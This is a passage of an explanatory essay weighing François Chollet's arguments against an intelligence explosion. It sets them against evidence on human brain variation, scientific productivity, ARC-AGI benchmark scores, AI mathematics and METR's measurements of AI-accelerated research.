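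Alexander considered several ways to reconcile machines' slow progress with the similarity of human brains. Perhaps people play chess with brains built for something else, like a child who can use a powerful gaming computer only to build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks. Perhaps machines are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, and their average falls among human scores. Or perhaps the human range is enormous. He imagined an IQ scale for all animals on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Brain volume weakly supports the idea of an enormous human range. In one sample of 46 men, it ran from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimeters, a gap not much smaller than the one between the smallest of those brains and a large chimpanzee's.

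Small differences between brains can also produce large differences in results. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study by Shockley, who found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. He argued that research requires several abilities whose effects multiply, so someone who is 50% better at each of eight abilities would produce about 26 times as much.

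If the human range is wide, the human record deserves more weight as evidence about machines than Yudkowsky gave it. That would help Chollet if achievement leveled off within the range, but the studies of scientific output suggest that it keeps rising. Alexander also worried that if evolution produced such a wide range in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists. Even if AI took many years to cross the human range, there might be no reason to expect its progress to stop at the top.

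Studies with harder tests, bigger samples and a way to count achievements rarer than patents could settle whether the returns to intelligence flatten among people. They would still not show what happens beyond the human range, because no human subject can think a thousand times faster than normal or make copies of their own brain.

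## Chollet's later answers and the evidence from AI

Chollet kept defending his essay after 2017 but changed the argument. In 2019 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that recursive self-improvement is "absolutely a real thing" and that people can speed up any problem-solving process. He still denied that this leads to an explosion, and again cited clever people as evidence.

### Einstein in the patent office

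Chollet told Fridman that many people today are probably as brilliant as Einstein was when he worked as a patent clerk. In his view, Einstein achieved what he did because he was a genius who met a big problem at the right time. Chollet said that someone who never meets such a problem has only "potential intelligence", and that a high IQ is "just a number".

The example doesn't suit the argument very well, since Einstein published special relativity in 1905 while working at the patent office. But he may well have been lucky that physics had such a problem ready to be solved.

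Luck of this kind matters less to a machine. Suppose one brilliant clerk in 1,000 finds the right problem. If a company sets 5,000 copies of an equally able program to work on different problems, and their chances are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one succeeds. The company can also give its program a list of famous open problems.

Chollet argued more generally that when you improve one part of a system whose parts depend on each other, another part becomes a bottleneck. In a clip from the same Lex Fridman Podcast episode, he compared this to a device that meets friction from the air around it. He said science has its own friction because researchers have to communicate with each other.

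### Is science speeding up?

Science was Chollet's main example of a system that improves itself. Discoveries lead to better computers and instruments, which make research faster. If self-improving systems tend to explode, science should too. Chollet repeated his 2017 claim that science makes only linear progress, even with exponentially more resources. The numbers of papers and patents grow exponentially, but he thought they reflect only how many people work in science.

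His evidence was a survey by the entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the physicist Michael Nielsen, described in *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck* (2018). They showed scientists pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries from their own field and asked which was more important. The ratings varied little by the decade of the discovery, except that they fell in physics after its great years early in the 20th century. But the Nobel committees give at most one prize per field each year, so if science produced ten times as many important discoveries, nine in ten would go without a prize and the survey could hardly detect the increase.

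In his 2017 reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky had appealed to world GDP, which grows exponentially. GDP is the value of everything people produce in a year, and it can rise because there are more workers or because old inventions spread to new places. It can also grow exponentially while discovery stays steady. If each decade's discoveries are equally important and raise output by 30%, output reaches 1.3 times its starting level after one decade, 1.69 times after two and about 2.2 times after three, while a graph of the discoveries' importance stays flat.

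Chollet's and Yudkowsky's figures could therefore both be right. Neither shows an explosion, since an economy growing 3% a year takes about 23 years to double.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argued against an intelligence explosion without relying on the careers of clever people. One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. He cites an estimate that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

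Diminishing returns slow a self-improving system, but they don't always stop it from accelerating. Suppose each advance in AI makes the next one twice as hard. Each advance may also add to the capacity for research, because better programs can do more of the work. If the first advance takes a year, the next three depend on how much capacity each one adds:

| Research capacity after each advance | Months taken by the first four advances |
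|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12, 16, 21, 28 |
| 2 times as much | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 3 times as much | 12, 8, 5.3, 3.6 |

The middle row resembles Chollet's account of science, in which resources grow just fast enough to keep up with rising difficulty. But governments and universities supplied most of those resources, so the history of science doesn't show how much research capacity an advance in AI would add. Chollet's bottlenecks still matter, because research capacity includes computers and experiments, and smarter software doesn't automatically provide more of either.

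### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet had also told Fridman that the idea of an intelligence explosion relies on a poor definition of intelligence. Later that year, Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, proposed his own. He defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how well a system turns what it knows and experiences into skill at new tasks. Without some of its weighting terms, his formula for one task is roughly

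score = skill reached × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the knowledge built into the system, and generalization difficulty is how far the task differs from what the system has already encountered. A system's intelligence is its average score over a chosen scope of tasks, so it can change with the scope. Suppose two programs each start with 10 units of priors and reach the same skill at a game. If the first needs 10 units of experience and the second needs 90, the first scores five times higher. According to a summary titled *chollet general intelligence test*, a system with more built-in knowledge likewise counts as less intelligent if it does no better on the task.

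Chollet's definition separates intelligence from skill. AlphaGo Zero played Go better than any person but needed millions of practice games, so by that definition it was very skilled but not very intelligent. However, Good's argument for an explosion requires only that machines become very skilled at designing AI. If a company can get that skill by spending enough on data and computers, a machine could start the explosion even if it scored low on Chollet's measure.

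The paper also introduced a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. The solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In a 2025 remark that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, Chollet called ARC-AGI-1 the most basic possible test of fluid intelligence and said that a system that fails it can hardly adapt to anything unfamiliar.

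### The ball and the tower

Chollet posted a new version of his view on X in 2026, apparently in early April or shortly before. The blogger Alex Towell quotes and disputes the post in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, and the Hashnode copy is dated 10 April. Chollet wrote that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compared increasing it to "making the ball rounder" rather than making a tower taller, and a ball that is already nearly round can't get much rounder. He thought people were already close to the optimum. Machines would have faster processing, more working memory and perfect recall, but he argued that people can get most of these benefits from tools.

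The game of twenty questions illustrates such a bound. If someone picks one of about a million objects, each equally likely, nobody can count on finding it with fewer than 20 yes-or-no questions, because each answer at best halves the possibilities. A player who needs 22 is already close to the limit, so a superintelligence could save only two questions.

In the 2017 essay, Chollet accepted that a much better brain was possible but argued that its environment would stop it from achieving much more. In 2026 he argued instead that a much better brain is hardly possible, at least as a learner. He also conceded part of Yudkowsky's case, since speed and memory are among the advantages that Yudkowsky had stressed.

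The claim that people are near the optimum is hard to check. Towell identifies the optimum with Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter ones more weight. No computer can run it exactly, and nobody has measured how close people come. People also differ a good deal in how quickly they learn, so they can't all be equally close to the limit.

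Towell accepts that people learn efficiently but rejects Chollet's point about tools. He argues that a notebook can store 500 variables, but a person can still think about only around seven at once and will miss any pattern that appears only when all 500 are considered together. His example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which relates thousands of interacting parts.

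A simpler case, eight coins that always land with an even number of heads, shows both the strength and the weakness of this argument. Any seven of the coins look like ordinary fair coins, so the pattern shows only in all eight together. Someone who writes each set of results in a row in a notebook can check for the pattern by counting the heads in each row, but first has to think of counting them. Notebooks help people more with testing ideas about large patterns than with coming up with those ideas.

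AlphaFold is weaker evidence against the claim about learning. It learned from a large collection of protein structures that people had determined in laboratories over decades, so it may not have been especially efficient with its data. It shows that a machine can go far beyond people without being a better learner in Chollet's sense.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, question whether there is a single scale of intelligence. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many environments. Turning that into one number requires deciding how much each task counts, and other weights that are about as reasonable would give very different results. They expect AI to combine superhuman ability at some tasks with surprising failures at others.

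Their argument counts against predictions of an AI with an IQ of 10,000, but also against Chollet's ball analogy. People may be close to the best possible at learning from a few examples but far from it at tasks that need a large working memory. Chollet himself told Fridman that people have little working memory and are bad at planning over many years.

The lack of a single scale doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, though. AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* compares the objection to dismissing the idea of machines larger than people because "largeness" is ill-defined. Good's definition doesn't need a single scale, because a machine that beats everyone at every intellectual task is ahead however you weight the tasks.

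### ARC-AGI in 2026

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI* page still defines intelligence as the efficiency of learning skills on unknown tasks. ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, runs the tests, and in March 2026 it launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. Players have to explore each game, work out its rules and discover the goal. AI models scored under 1% at the launch. These are some later scores from ARC Prize's *Results*:

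| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | OpenAI GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| 2 September | OpenAI GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 9 November | Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| 17 November | OpenAI GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

In his April reply, Towell accepted ARC scores as evidence for Chollet because people scored about 85% and AI systems scored much less, but that evidence is now out of date.

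ARC-AGI-3 also measures how quickly players learn, by counting their actions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, compares the model with about 500 members of the public. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games.

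The result depends partly on the software that connects the model to the games. Astra's best score was 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It reached 99.9% with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. That run cost about $19,000, while people received roughly $13 per game before bonuses.

These scores are the most direct test of the ball claim. If a program needs half as many actions as the median person, the median person is not at the optimum for these games. But a factor of two is small compared with talk of a 10,000 IQ, and every count includes moves that any solution requires. Astra also learned from an enormous amount of text before its first game, which would count against it under Chollet's formula. People start with years of experience and whatever evolution built in, and there are no agreed units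 for comparing that with Astra's training.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games are predictable and have fixed goals. Chollet reviewed the report before publication.

### Mathematics and AI research

In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) had already reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a collection of extremely hard problems. The best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025.

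These results contradict, at least in mathematics, Chollet's 2017 claim that today's environment would hold even a superhuman AI to about the level of a smart person. Chollet could reply that people and machines did the work together, as his account of a self-improving civilization predicts. That description is fair, but it no longer gives much reason to expect slow progress.

The proof is little evidence either way on whether people are near-optimal learners. A mathematician doesn't need new observations of the world to prove a theorem, because the axioms already determine what follows from them. The hard part is finding the proof, and a machine can search faster and keep more in memory even if it learns no better than a person. So the ball claim could be true without much limiting what machines achieve in mathematics.

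AI research is more important for the loop in Good's argument. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. METR (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks. Progress on this scale is not linear. But companies have also spent far more on computing, so the trend doesn't show how much of the improvement AI itself produced.

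METR tried to estimate that in a separate report, which Anthropic commissioned. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's benchmark scores improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with writing code, "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic removed the most useful evidence from the published version, saying it could help competitors.

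If the estimate is right, AI help alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.8. By the speed-up formula used for Yudkowsky's fast researchers, even infinitely fast help could have that effect only if it covered work that had taken at least 44% of research time. This would contradict Chollet's 2017 statement that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI.

This still isn't an explosion, which would require each gain to keep adding research capacity faster than the problems get harder. One year's estimate can't show whether that will happen. Lambert (2026) writes in *Lossy self-improvement* that AI is making AI research much easier but does not expect a fast takeoff, a view close to Chollet's in 2019.

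### Forecasting and laboratory work

AI has also improved quickly at forecasting, but so far only to about the level of the best people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI programs on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was about as small in the spring, but a year before that it had been 20 points.

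Chollet's idea of an optimum fits forecasting fairly well. If an event has a 70% chance of happening and nobody can find out more in advance, no forecaster can do better than to predict 70%. People and machines may be tied because both are near such a limit, but they would also be tied for a time if the machines were overtaking people. If the programs keep pulling ahead over the next few rounds, the professionals were not near the limit.

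The clearest support for Chollet's 2019 argument comes from a survey of 637 working scientists in the United States and Britain, *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026). On average, the scientists said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues concluded that when AI speeds up the early stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing. Chollet had predicted this pattern, although the survey doesn't show that science as a whole is no faster.

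Machines may also relieve the new bottleneck. Morning Coffee's *Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?* (2026) treats Chollet's point about the environment as "a recipe, not a restriction", because engineers can improve an AI's surroundings as well as its software, for example by giving it automated chemistry laboratories. More laboratories could test many hypotheses at once, but they could not shorten a medical trial that has to follow its patients for five years.
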